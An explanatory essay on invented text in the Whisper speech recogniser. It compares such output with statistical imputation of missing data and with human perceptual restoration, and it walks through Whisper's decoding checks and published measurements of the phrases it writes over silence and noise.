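# Invented text in silence: speech recognisers, generative models and the statistics of missing data

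## Speech recognition and imputation: the background

Automatic speech recognition software converts recorded speech into text. Many current recognisers are generative models, which write a transcript piece by piece, much as a chatbot writes an answer. They are usually accurate, but when a recording contains silence, noise or a long pause, they occasionally write fluent sentences that nobody said.

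In one recording, an interviewee says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran the clip twice through Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022. The April 2023 transcript began with bread and butter and then continued, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." The May transcript gave a different recipe, in which the cook takes two or three sticks and must "dip them both in the mixed egg wash and coat". The clip comes from AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews with people who have aphasia (a language disorder that follows brain injury, often a stroke) and with a comparison group who do not. Koenecke and colleagues do not say which group this speaker belonged to.

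Researchers usually call such output hallucination. A plainer name is invented text: words in a model's output that nothing in the input supports.

Statisticians also fill gaps in their data, a practice they call imputation. When someone leaves a survey question blank, a statistician may construct an answer and carry on with the analysis. There are rules for when this is sound and how to report the uncertainty it adds. Whether those rules are useful for a speech recogniser depends on how the recogniser works and what exactly it puts in the gap.

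### How Whisper turns sound into text

Sound reaches a computer as a long list of measurements, 16,000 a second in Whisper's case. The design that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe first converts this list into a spectrogram, a picture of which pitches are loud at which moment. The program takes a slice of sound 25 milliseconds long, measures the energy in 80 frequency bands, moves along by 10 milliseconds and does it again. Thirty seconds of audio become a grid 3,000 columns wide and 80 rows high. (A later version, large-v3, uses 128 bands.)

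Whisper always processes audio in 30-second windows. Software feeds in a longer recording as a series of windows and pads a shorter one with silence to 30 seconds. A ten-second clip, about the average length in the aphasia recordings, therefore reaches Whisper with twenty seconds of silence added.

Two neural networks do the rest. The encoder takes in the whole grid and turns it into 1,500 lists of numbers, one for every 20 milliseconds, each of which describes the sound at that point in the light of the sound around it. The encoder produces no words. Those come from the decoder, which writes the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At every step the decoder computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the encoder's output and the tokens already on the page. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of these steps:

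$$P(y_1,\dots,y_N \mid H)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},\,H)$$

Here $H$ is the encoder's output and $y_i$ is the token in position $i$. *Distil-Whisper* (2023), which presents a smaller model distilled from Whisper, gives the same conditional form. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats until the decoder produces an end token. A few other special tokens mark the start, set the language and the task, or indicate that the window contains no speech.

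A language model predicts the next token from the preceding text alone. Radford and colleagues call Whisper's decoder an "audio-conditional language model", which is accurate because without $H$ the decoder would be a language model. The word "butter" is likely to follow "combine the softened", regardless of the audio. For part of the training, they also gave the decoder the text of the preceding window, hoping it would learn to use this context to resolve unclear audio.

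### Why a model from 2022 still matters

Whisper is no longer the most accurate recogniser. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) quotes an average of 8.1 errors per hundred words for Canary-1B-v2, a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, against 9.9 for Whisper large-v3 on the same 25 languages. But Whisper covers 99 languages, while Canary covers only those 25, and Whisper's licence also allows commercial use. Large-v3 had about 4.6 million downloads a month when Zolkepli wrote, against 568,000 for the nearest open rival. The faster large-v3-turbo had 7.8 million in one month of 2026, according to the page that hosts OpenAI's *Whisper* model card. The gap is wide, although downloads are a poor count of users because one server can fetch the same file many times.

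On 26 February 2027 OpenAI will shut down whisper-1, the version of Whisper it hosts for developers, and it recommends two newer models, gpt-transcribe and gpt-live-transcribe. The shutdown does not affect the Whisper files that people download and run on their own machines. Transcripts from the new models still need checking. The models accept a list of words to expect in the audio, and OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) advises users to confirm that none of these words appear in a transcript when nobody spoke them.

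Developers also use Whisper's transcripts to train other models. Transcribing audio by hand is slow and expensive, so they often run an existing recogniser over unlabelled recordings and train a new model on the output. Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, a Japanese model, were both trained this way. Zolkepli finds the same practice in Granary, the 25-language collection on which NVIDIA trained Canary. Whisper large-v3 was itself trained on 5 million hours of audio, 4 million of which had transcripts generated by large-v2, according to OpenAI's *Whisper* model card for large-v3.

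OpenAI's model card for Whisper warns that the output may include text nobody spoke, and recommends against using the model in high-risk settings. Fortune (2024) reported that medical centres were nonetheless rushing to adopt Whisper-based tools for consultations between patients and doctors. It also reported that a University of Michigan researcher had found invented text in eight out of every ten public-meeting transcripts he inspected.

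That figure may be consistent with the aphasia recordings, where roughly one clip in a hundred contained invented text. The aphasia clips averaged ten seconds, so a twenty-minute meeting is as long as 120 of them. If each ten-second stretch carried an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one invention would be $1-0.99^{120}$, or about 70%. This is only a rough check, because meetings differ from interviews and inventions probably cluster, but it shows how a low rate per clip can leave invented text in most long transcripts.

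### Kinds of error, and the score that mixes them

Many wrong transcripts contain no invented text. The most familiar mistake is mishearing, where the recogniser replaces a word with something that sounds similar. Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, give the example of "miller made her" for "millimeter". Koenecke and colleagues mention "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", an error that a reader can usually correct without hearing the audio.

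In looping, the decoder repeats a word or phrase far more times than the recording warrants. A model in Frieske and Shi's study transcribed "indeed ah" as "ay" written ten times. Invented text, by contrast, reads well. For a line about a Captain Lake who did not look like a London dandy, the output was a short scene with dialogue between Annabel and her Aunt Rachel.

These categories can overlap. In one transcript, an AphasiaBank speaker's description of Cinderella's arrival at the ball continues, "And she's wearing a pretty dress. And she's wearing a pretty." This is both a loop and something the speaker never said. Definitions also differ. Frieske and Shi use "hallucination" only for fluent transcripts unrelated in meaning to the utterance. The bread transcript would partly fall outside that definition because it starts faithfully enough. Looking for unsupported words instead of unrelated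 transcripts avoids this problem but requires someone to compare the text with the audio.

Radford and colleagues observed that larger Whisper models got steadily better at telling similar-sounding words apart, but repeat loops and complete inventions were harder to reduce.

The standard measure of accuracy puts all of this into one number. To compute the word error rate, researchers line up the transcript with the words actually spoken and count the differences:

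$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of words the recogniser replaces, $D$ the number it leaves out, $I$ the number it adds, and $N$ the number spoken. In a made-up example, someone says "the father climbed up the tree to get the cat", which is ten words, and two recognisers produce the following.

| Transcript | S | D | I | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the farther climbed up the three to get the cap | 3 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
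| the father climbed up the tree to get the cat he was drunk | 0 | 0 | 3 | 30% |

A reader could probably mend "farther", "three" and "cap". Nobody who reads "he was drunk" would see anything to mend.

Averaging over many clips makes the problem even harder to see. If a recogniser adds the nine-word sentence about the mixing bowl to ten of 1,000 clips, each 16 words long, that is 90 extra words against 16,000 spoken, and the word error rate rises by less than 0.6 of a percentage point. The gap between Canary and Whisper is three times as large. Anyone choosing a recogniser by its average score could easily miss the ten transcripts that contain the invented sentence.

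Frieske and Shi saw something similar when they deliberately damaged the training data. They trained one model on 360 hours of audiobooks with correct transcripts, and another on the same hours plus a set of repeated clips, each paired with unrelated sentences. On clean test speech, the first model had a word error rate of 7.27% and the second a slightly better 6.99%. A low word error rate is therefore weak evidence that a model does not invent text, although it reflects some kinds of damage. The rate rose to 16.78% when the false transcripts were repeated instead of the audio.

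The measure is undefined when nobody speaks, because the correct transcript is empty and $N$ is zero. Evaluators have to use another measure, typically the share of speechless clips on which the model writes anything. This share needs a careful definition because it depends on whether punctuation alone counts as output. On 42 clips of room tone, Zolkepli found that large-v3 wrote words on 61.9% and produced some output on all of them, if a bare full stop counts.

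### Filling a gap in a table

Imputation is easiest to see in a small survey. In this invented example, one of the five people has not stated an income.

| Name | Occupation | Age | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | nurse | 34 | 38,000 |
| Ben | teacher | 41 | 42,000 |
| Carla | surgeon | 52 | 120,000 |
| Dev | nurse | 36 | (blank) |
| Ella | shop assistant | 23 | 24,000 |

An analyst who wants the group's average income can leave Dev out or fill in the blank with an estimate. The crudest estimate is the mean of the other four incomes, 56,000. It is a poor guess because Carla's salary raises the mean, so Dev is assigned far more than the other nurse earns. It also makes incomes look less varied than they are, because it adds a value exactly at the mean.

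A better guess comes from someone who resembles Dev. Ana is a nurse of nearly the same age, so the analyst copies her 38,000 for Dev. The copied figure is believable, which is risky because a later reader of the table cannot tell that Dev never reported it.

The analyst can also account for uncertainty about the missing wage. Suppose the analyst estimates from outside wage figures that a nurse of 36 earns about 39,000, give or take 4,000. The analyst draws five values at random from that distribution, say 36,000, 41,000, 39,000, 45,000 and 34,000, and calculates the group's average once with each.

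| How the analyst fills the blank | Dev's income | Average of all five people |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the other four | 56,000 | 56,000 |
| Copy from Ana | 38,000 | 52,400 |
| Five random draws | 34,000 to 45,000 | 51,600 to 53,800 |

Statisticians call this last method multiple imputation. It shows the analyst how much the blank matters. Here the average varies by 2,200 depending on the draw, and an honest report of the average has to allow for that. Neither this method nor any other could recover Dev's actual income from this table. Whatever the method, a careful analyst also flags the value in the record to show that it was filled in rather than reported.

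Compared with this table, the recipe in the bread transcript looks like an imputed value with no flag. Where the recording had no more words, the decoder added a sentence that was plausible given the text so far, and it appears in the same type as the words about bread. The April and May runs resemble two random draws. The difference between them exposes the invention, but an ordinary user transcribes a recording only once and never sees that difference.

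The similarity may be superficial, because Dev has an income even if it is missing from the form, but there may be no missing sentence in a pause. How much of the statisticians' practice applies to speech recognition depends on three questions.

- What triggers an invention? The statistician Donald Rubin classed gaps by what causes a value to go missing, and a classification like that would be useful here if it predicted which recordings lead a model to invent.
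- How much confidence does a filled gap deserve, and how should a transcript show it? Repeated runs are one way to find out, but a model can also produce the same wrong sentence every time.
- Can a model learn abstention, that is, to leave the gap empty or report that the audio does not settle the words, without also dropping words that somebody really spoke?

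## Is silence a missing value or an empty one?

Roderick Little and Donald Rubin's standard textbook, *Statistical Analysis with Missing Data* (2019), defines an unobserved value as missing if it would be meaningful for the analysis had someone observed it. Dev's income can be missing in this sense because Dev has an income. The same is true when a household refuses to state its income, or when a machine breaks down and an experiment loses some results. Both cases have "actual underlying values" that better survey methods or better maintenance would have captured. Little and Rubin are less comfortable treating a value as missing when someone in an opinion poll cannot choose between two candidates, because that person may have no preference to record.

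Room tone, the faint hum of a room in which nobody is speaking, contains no missing speech. A better microphone would only record the hum more clearly. The value is absent, meaning that there is nothing to record, so there is no sentence to impute and an empty transcript is complete and correct. If a speech recogniser transcribes room tone as a recipe, the recipe is not even a bad estimate, because there is no true sentence to compare it with.

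### "Refused" and "not applicable"

Survey researchers have long distinguished missing answers from answers that don't exist. *Missing data in ecology* (Dumelle, Trangucci and colleagues, 2025) gives the example question "How well do you get along with your siblings?" If someone with a brother declines to answer, the value is missing, but an only child has no answer to give. Careful survey researchers code the first case as "refused" and the second as "not applicable". They impute only the refusals, because filling in "fairly well" for an only child would imply a sibling who doesn't exist.

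Dumelle and colleagues address the same problem in a survey of American wetlands, where field crews cannot measure the chemistry of surface water at a wetland that has none. The remedy is a contingency variable, a yes-or-no column that records whether a measurement was possible. The analyst can then report the share of wetlands that have surface water and average the nitrogen levels across only those wetlands. Standard missing-data theory, including Rubin's classes of missingness, applies only after this split.

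A blank often does not show whether a value is missing or does not exist. Before a referendum, some people who refuse to answer a pollster will vote but prefer to keep their choice private, so a "yes" or a "no" exists. Others will not vote, so there is no "yes" or "no" to record, yet their forms look the same. Outside information sometimes helps. In a drug trial that measures quality of life after a year, the register of deaths distinguishes patients who died, and so have no score, from patients who missed the appointment.

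### Six gaps in a recording

A recording can have a gap for at least six reasons, and the survey distinction sorts most of them fairly cleanly.

| The gap | True transcript at that point | Does a hidden value exist? | Could a guess be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room tone | Empty | No | No |
| A pause between two sentences | Empty, or a full stop | No | No |
| A word drowned by a cough | The word | Yes | Yes, often |
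| A lost stretch of a phone call | Whatever the caller said, if anything | Usually | For a word, yes; for a sentence, hardly |
| Slurred speech | The words the speaker pronounced | Partly: the sound is there but unclear | Yes, often |
| A speaker with aphasia searches for a word and never says it | Empty, if the transcript records speech | Perhaps, in the speaker's mind | Perhaps, but only the speaker could confirm it |

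It is hard to judge how far a transcript of speech has drifted from what was said, but any text transcribed from non-speech audio (sound with no spoken words in it) is invented. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) therefore used non-speech audio in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. They assembled 301,317 clips of everyday sounds, artificial noise and silence, and excluded anything whose tags suggested voices or music. Whisper large-v3 produced letters or numbers for 40.3% of them.

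Some of that output describes the sound. On recordings of animals, the model often wrote words like "woof". A captioner for deaf viewers might want to include that "woof", so calling the true transcript empty assumes that a transcript contains only spoken words.

When a speaker pauses between sentences, the microphone records the whole pause. A transcriber might mark it with a full stop.

The cough is different because the speaker did say the word, and a microphone nearer the mouth would probably have caught it. The rest of the sentence limits which word it could be, often to just one.

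A dropped phone line can also hide real words. A recording at the caller's end would contain them, but the listener hears only silence. Context may restore a missing syllable but rarely a whole sentence, because too many different sentences would fit. The gap may also have hidden nothing, if the caller was pausing when the line dropped.

When speech is slurred, the recording is complete but it is unclear which words the sounds represent. Statisticians are more likely to call this measurement error than missing data. A wrong guess is usually a mishearing that stays fairly close to the sound, whereas a dropped call leaves no sound to guess from.

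### The word that never came

The aphasia case is harder to classify. Little and Rubin's definition depends heavily on the word "meaningful", as Trangucci remarks in *lecture 1 notes*, written for a course on missing data. A missing value has to be meaningful for a particular analysis, and people use transcripts for different things.

The gap is empty if the transcript should record what was said, because nobody said the word. If it should record what was meant, the gap looks like a missing value, since the speaker may have had a definite word in mind and might have said it with more time or a picture to point at. A listener could also make a good guess. The AphasiaBank interviews include picture descriptions and retellings of familiar stories, and anyone who knows Cinderella has a fair chance of supplying "slipper". But only the speaker can confirm the guess, and sometimes the speaker may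 have a thought but no particular word for it yet.

Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, asked people with aphasia in a Boston University group which of several transcripts of one sentence they wanted. The fullest begins "H- h- he he wanted to, they were um", and the shortest is "He wanted to, they were having a ball". All six people who answered chose the shortest and strongly agreed that it came closest to what they had intended to say.

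Only six people from one group answered, but they favoured meaning over sound. Their answer does not support filling the pause, because the versions in the series differ only in what they leave out, and none contains a word the speaker did not say. All the participants were concerned when the researchers showed them examples of Whisper's invented text.

Other readers need more detail. Mei and colleagues point out that a doctor diagnosing aphasia or a therapist following a patient's recovery may want every repetition, and some participants wanted a fuller record of their own progress. For a therapist, an inserted "slipper" would be a serious error because it would hide the difficulty the therapist is trying to measure. So even when a transcript is intended to record what the speaker meant, it should include the word only as a suggestion for the speaker to accept or reject.

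### How listeners treat a cough and a silence

People fill gaps in speech too, without noticing. The psychologist Richard Warren showed this in *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds* (1970). He tape-recorded the sentence "The state governors met with their respective legislatures convening in the capital city", cut out the first "s" of "legislatures" along with the edges of the neighbouring sounds, and spliced in a cough of the same length, 120 milliseconds.

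Nineteen of 20 students said no speech sound was missing. The twentieth thought one was missing but picked the wrong one. Nobody could say where the cough had occurred, and half placed it outside the word altogether. Colleagues who knew about the cut still heard the "s" as clearly as the sounds really there. A pure tone in place of the cough fooled all 20 members of a second group.

Only an "s" can fill the gap in "legislatures" to make an English word. An unpublished experiment by Gary Sherman, which Warren describes, used a gap that more than one sound could fill. A cough came just before the sounds "ite", which could be the end of "kite" or "bite". When the rest of the sentence called for something that snarling dogs do, listeners clearly heard "bite" or "fight".

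In Warren's early work, listeners noticed a silent gap and knew where it was. Warren and Obusek, in *Speech perception and phonemic restorations* (1971), found the contrast less absolute. They played the sentence four times to each of nine groups of 20 students. One group knew about the cut beforehand. After each playing, they asked the other eight groups whether the interruption had replaced any speech sound.

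| What replaced the "s" | Said nothing was missing, first hearing | Fourth hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Cough | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Silence | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Most people missed the silent gap at first but learned to hear it with practice, while practice did not help with the cough. The difference is much larger if we count only answers in which the listener put the interruption in the right place and recognised that it had replaced a sound. The silence group gave 24 such answers out of 80, while the seven groups who heard a cough, tone or buzz in place of speech gave one out of 560.

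Warren and Obusek compare this to a reader who notices when a letter has been erased, but who, when ink covers the letter, still seems to see it clearly and perceives the blot as a transparent smear elsewhere on the page. They think listeners treat silence and noise differently because the two usually come from different sources. A cough from the audience isn't part of the talk, so listeners do well to discount it, whereas silence usually comes from the speaker and helps show where words and phrases end.

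The illusion is useful because in ordinary life there usually is a speech sound under the cough. Warren's later online posting *By any other name* describes restoration as a process that recovers parts of a signal "if they have actually been masked". When listeners restore a faint sound, the noise that interrupts it seems quieter. Warren's explanation is that the brain treats part of its response to the noise as a response to the missing sound. On this account, listeners fill a gap mainly when it contains a sound loud enough to hide speech. They can't tell which sound they have filled in, though, and even students whom Warren and Obusek told about the cut could not find the missing "s".

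Whisper does not show a comparable difference between noise and silence. Barański and colleagues took 80 speech clips that it transcribed correctly and added either silence or non-speech sounds to them. Whisper then produced loops or phrases from a list of its frequent inventions in 17.1% of the clips with added silence and 21.1% of those with added sounds. Even 17% is a high rate, since silence contains nothing to mishear. The comparison with Warren's students is loose, because the added stretches lasted between one and 30 seconds, while the missing "s" lasted about a tenth of a second.

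### Recognisers that marked what was hidden

Some older speech recognisers explicitly distinguished covered from uncovered sound. The University of Sheffield's *Robust Speech Recognition with Missing Data* explains that in the 1990s, recognition accuracy fell quickly in even modest steady noise, while people could follow speech when the noise had more energy than the voice. Cooke, Green and Crawford (1994), in *Handling missing data in speech recognition*, proposed treating noisy speech as partly hidden, or "occluded". The method became known as missing-feature recognition.

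The software first marks each cell of the spectrogram (one frequency band at one moment) as reliable if speech dominates it and unreliable if noise does. Then it decodes the words from the reliable cells. *Robust automatic speech recognition with missing and uncertain acoustic data* shows how to adapt a hidden Markov model to do this. This older kind of recogniser stores a probability distribution of energies for each speech sound and searches for the sequence of sounds that best fits the recording. Green, Barker and colleagues (2001), in *Handling Missing and Unreliable Information in Speech Recognition*, say the main advantage of the approach is that it assumes very little about the noise.

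There are two ways to handle the unreliable cells. Write $x_p$ for the energies in the reliable cells, $x_m$ for the speech energies that the noise covers, and $C$ for a candidate speech sound. The simplest approach, according to Morris, Cooke and Green (1998), is imputation. The software estimates the covered energies, puts the estimate $\hat{x}_m$ in the gap and carries on as if the data were complete:

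$$\hat{C}=\arg\max_C \; f(x_p,\hat{x}_m \mid C)\,P(C)$$

The alternative, marginalisation, never settles on a value. It adds up the probability over every value that the covered energies could have had:

$$f(x_p \mid C)=\int f(x_p,x_m \mid C)\,dx_m$$

Noise adds energy to speech, so the speech in a covered cell can hardly have been louder than the total sound the microphone recorded there. The sum can therefore stop at the observed energy.

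A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose the recogniser has to choose between "s" and "f", which are equally likely beforehand, and a cough covers the one band that separates them. In that band an "s" has an energy anywhere from 4 to 12, all values being equally likely, and an "f" anywhere from 0 to 8. The cough and whatever lies under it together measure 5. (Only the comparison within each row of the table means anything.)

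| Treatment of the covered band | Support for "s" | Support for "f" |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the overall average, 6 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Fill in the average of the values that fit under 5, about 2.8 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Sum over all values up to 5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

The overall average of 6 produces a tie, and it is impossible because it is more than the microphone recorded. The better estimate of 2.8 makes "f" look certain, although an "s" was possible. The sum favours "f" by five to one, which is correct given these assumptions. Filling in a single value loses the uncertainty, just as a single guess at Dev's income would.

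The Sheffield group's project page, *SpandH*, presents results from marginalisation with such limits and reports a further gain from replacing the yes-or-no marking with a probability that each cell was speech. Imputation can still do well if developers train the recogniser on imputed data, because the recogniser then better tolerates errors in the filled-in values.

Because of this limit, a band that measures close to zero has no room for an "s" or an "f", and silence is the only candidate that fits. The empty cell is then an observation that counts against speech. A very loud noise could hide any speech sound, so all candidates get about the same support and the decision depends on $P(C)$, the recogniser's prior, which is what it tends to write when the input contains no information about the words. Even this careful design would produce words under a long, loud noise if "no speech" were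 not among its candidates.

The argument doesn't hold for a dropped phone call, because the network removes the caller's voice instead of covering it with other sound. Zero energy at the receiving end doesn't limit what the caller could have said.

Whisper's encoder takes in the whole spectrogram without a separate record of which cells noise has covered, so the model has to learn in training to distinguish a word hidden by noise from a stretch without speech.

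### When the audio does not settle it

One objection is that the distinction between missing and absent values, even if sound, would not determine what a recogniser should write, because a recogniser has only the audio to work from. If two seconds of perfect silence can mean either that a caller paused or that the line dropped, the input is the same in both cases, and no model can reliably give the right transcript for each.

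The premise is correct for truly identical inputs, but these are probably less common than it suggests. Warren and Obusek made their silent gap by splicing in a quiet piece of the recorded tape, because blank tape sounds noticeably different. A live microphone also picks up some hiss, and phone software can log the data it failed to receive. The ambiguity is worse for Whisper than for most recognisers, because its software pads every short clip with silence, so a stretch of pure silence may mean either a lost connection or the end of the file.

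Where the inputs really are identical, the recogniser can still go by the odds. Let $h$ mean that the gap hides words, and let $a$ be the audio. The chance that a particular guess $w$ is right is

$$P(w \text{ is right} \mid a)=P(h \mid a)\times P(w \mid h,a)$$

and the chance that the gap is truly empty is $1-P(h \mid a)$. With invented but plausible figures:

| Gap | Chance that it hides words | Chance that the best guess is right, if so | Guess is right | Empty is right |
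|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough in mid-sentence | 98% | 95% | 93% | 2% |
| Two silent seconds, cause unknown | 50% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Two silent seconds, log shows lost data | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 10% |

Even when the cause of a silence is unknown, a speech recogniser should not fill it with a guessed sentence. If there are even odds that the caller said something, an empty transcript is still a hundred times more likely to be right than the best guess. If the log shows that data went missing, neither an empty transcript nor a guess is a good answer, and the recogniser should output a note that words may have been lost.

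Taking the decision in two steps, as in a survey, answers the objection. The recogniser first estimates whether the gap hides any words, much as the contingency variable in the wetland data shows whether there is a value to record, and guesses at them only if it probably does. It also needs a way to report words that it cannot recover. Dumelle and colleagues warn against coding a missing measurement as zero where zero could be a true reading, and a blank transcript is ambiguous in the same way if it can mean either that nobody spoke or that the words were lost.

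Whisper has a special token for a window without speech, which is a crude form of the first step. Voice activity detectors, which are separate programs, perform this step before transcription by marking which stretches of audio contain speech. They use only the recorded sound, so they cannot distinguish a silent caller from a dropped line.

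## Where the invented words come from

Whisper has a token that marks a window as having no speech, yet it still produces sentences when the audio contains only room tone. OpenAI publishes the code that determines when this token takes effect, and Radford and colleagues give most of its default settings, so we can trace how the program handles thirty seconds of silence.

### One silent window, step by step

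Whether the audio contains speech or only room tone, the encoder turns it into 1,500 lists of numbers and passes them to the decoder.

The decoder then takes the start token and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In training, the next token was a language token if the window contained speech and the no-speech token if it didn't. A copy of OpenAI's decoding code, Hugging Face's *sovits5.0 / whisper /decoding.py*, shows that the software stores the probability of the no-speech token but prevents the decoder from writing it. The software then supplies a language token and a task token. If the user hasn't chosen a language, it can pick the most likely one, even if the audio is only a hum. The decoder therefore starts writing after tokens that normally came before speech in training.

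The code also prevents the decoder from choosing the end token first. By default, the decoder must start with a time marker between zero and one second, so it can still stop at the next step with an empty transcript. With time markers switched off, it has to write something, even just a full stop, before it can end.

Suppose it writes "Thanks for watching", with these made-up probabilities (leaving out the time markers):

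| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| for | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| watching | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| end of text | 0.90 | −0.11 |

The software now runs two checks. The first averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives −0.37 here, and fails the text if the average is below −1. That limit corresponds to a typical probability of 37% per token. OpenAI's *Create transcription*, the reference page for its transcription service, includes a real sentence about a beach with an average of −0.29. The second check compresses the text with gzip and fails it if the original is more than 2.4 times as long as the compressed version. Repetitive text compresses well, so this check catches loops.

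When either check fails, the software decodes the window again at a higher temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of tokens. If $z_i$ is the decoder's raw score for token $i$, the probability of choosing it at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At temperature 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token. If one token is four times as probable as the only alternative at temperature 1, it is about 1,000 times as probable at 0.2. The software starts at 0 and raises the temperature in steps of 0.2 until the text passes or the temperature reaches 1.0. If every attempt fails, the software keeps the last one.

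The stored no-speech probability comes in at the end. According to the manual that Mintlify hosts, the software treats a window as silent only if this probability is above 0.6 *and* the average log-probability is below −1. Radford and colleagues had found the no-speech probability unreliable by itself. But requiring both conditions means that a confident invention gets through:

| Output over the silent window (invented figures) | Average log-probability | No-speech probability | What the software does |
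|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks for watching" | −0.37 | 0.95 | Keeps the text |
| A sentence of unlikely words | −1.4 | 0.95 | Discards the text |
| The same sentence | −1.4 | 0.40 | Tries again at a higher temperature |
| One word repeated fifty times | −0.2 | 0.95 | Tries again at a higher temperature |

The last row was different for a time. SemanticDiff's *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments* records a change that skipped the reruns whenever the no-speech probability was high. If the recogniser produced looping text over silence with a good average log-probability, it then neither reran the segment nor discarded the text under the final rule. A later correction, SemanticDiff's *Bugfix*, limited the skipping to text that had failed the log-probability check.

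Text that survives can also affect the next window, because the software gives it to the decoder as context unless producing it needed a temperature of 0.5 or more. A loop can therefore carry over from one window to the next.

One weakness of the scheme is that the same decoder produces both the no-speech estimate and the invented sentence. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, measured how often text remained at the default no-speech threshold of 0.6. On 8,732 clips of city sounds, text remained for 12.33% of clips with Whisper small, 14.52% with medium and 76.08% with large-v3. On a smaller set of environmental sounds, the figures were 23.50%, 26.50% and 44.25%. Some users don't get even this protection. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program companies use to serve models to many users at once, has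 no settings for any of these thresholds.

### Falling back on the prior

The checks explain why invented text survives, but not why the decoder writes it. The usual explanation, which Zolkepli also gives, is that when the sound is weak or missing the decoder's prior takes over. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let $w$ be a possible transcript, including the empty one, and $a$ the audio:

$$P(w\mid a)=\frac{P(a\mid w)\,P(w)}{\sum_{w'}P(a\mid w')\,P(w')}$$

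$P(w)$ is the prior, the probability of the transcript before anyone hears the recording. $P(a\mid w)$ is the probability of getting this audio if $w$ is the true transcript. If it is the same number $c$ for every transcript, $c$ cancels, and since the priors add up to 1,

$$P(w\mid a)=\frac{c\,P(w)}{c\sum_{w'}P(w')}=P(w)$$

The audio has then changed nothing, and the best guess is whatever was most common to begin with.

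As with the covered bands of a spectrogram, a deafening noise comes close to meeting this condition and room tone doesn't. Suppose a quiet recording is 10,000 times as likely when nobody speaks as when somebody does, and take a made-up prior that strongly favours words:

| Transcript | Prior | After a deafening noise | After quiet room tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5% | 5% | 99.8% |
| "Thank you" | 20% | 20% | 0.04% |
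| Anything else | 75% | 75% | 0.15% |

A recogniser that applied Bayes' rule correctly would therefore output no text for room tone. The prior may explain *which* words Whisper writes there, but something else must explain why it writes any at all.

Information about whether the audio contains speech does seem to reach the decoder. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) examined the decoder's internal values for speech and for non-speech audio, concentrating on sounds that Whisper had turned into coherent words. It reports that a simple linear rule could use these values to distinguish speech from non-speech, although Whisper wrote confident text for both.

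The more likely cause is training. Whisper learns $P(w\mid a)$ directly from pairs of recordings and transcripts, rather than multiplying a prior by a likelihood, so for any sound it tends towards the text that accompanied similar sounds in the training data. Radford and colleagues included windows without speech but sampled them at a reduced rate, so the model was trained on fewer empty transcripts than the source recordings would have supplied. Their transcripts also came from the internet, where captions can contain text that nobody speaks.

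Whisper's developers found that early versions guessed speakers' names, nearly always wrongly, because many training transcripts named the person talking. They stopped this by briefly training the model further on transcripts without such labels. If captions in the training data had also put sign-offs and credits over closing music, Whisper would learn to write them over music in the same way.

"Falling back on the prior" is a loose description of what Whisper does, because Whisper has no separate $P(w)$. Engineers can approximate one by scoring text without the acoustic input, a technique called internal language model estimation. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) lists this technique among the existing remedies, most of which are based on the view that the fault lies in the part of the recogniser that predicts text.

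### What Whisper writes over noise

Barański and colleagues' non-speech collection gives some idea of what this informal prior contains. They ran large-v3 at temperature 0, so there were no reruns, and got words or numbers for 121,378 of the 301,317 files (the earlier 40.3%). "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of these inventions, and the ten most common outputs made up half.

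They also scored each phrase with a simple language model built from Wikipedia, where a log-probability closer to zero means a more ordinary phrase.

| Whisper's output | Log-probability in the Wikipedia model | Share of inventions |
|---|---|---|
| "Thank you" | −9.22 | 24.76% |
| "Thanks for watching" | −13.32 | 10.32% |
| "So" | −7.76 | 3.80% |
| "The" | −6.67 | 2.50% |
| A subtitle credit to the Amara.org community | −31.13 | 0.46% |

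Whisper's invented phrases don't follow the frequencies of ordinary written English. If they did, "the" would appear more often than "thank you", and the credit for Amara, a subtitling site, would be billions of times rarer than "thank you", not 54 times rarer. An encyclopaedia is a poor guide to how people talk, which probably explains the low score of "thank you". That doesn't explain the subtitle credits, because people don't say those in conversation either. Barański and colleagues attribute such phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts.

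Two thirds of the invented outputs were repeated phrases, and the remaining third, about 40,000 outputs, appeared only once each.

In a second experiment, they cut or joined 200 of the files to fixed lengths. In a fourth, they added sounds of the same lengths before, after or on both sides of 80 speech clips. The last column below includes only loops and phrases from a list of frequent inventions, so it misses other invented sentences and is probably too low.

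| Length of the non-speech audio | By itself: Whisper wrote words | By itself: share of inventions among the 30 commonest | Added to speech: detected inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 84.2% | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 47.1% | 11.9% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 47.5% | 27.8% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 84.6% | 44.5% |

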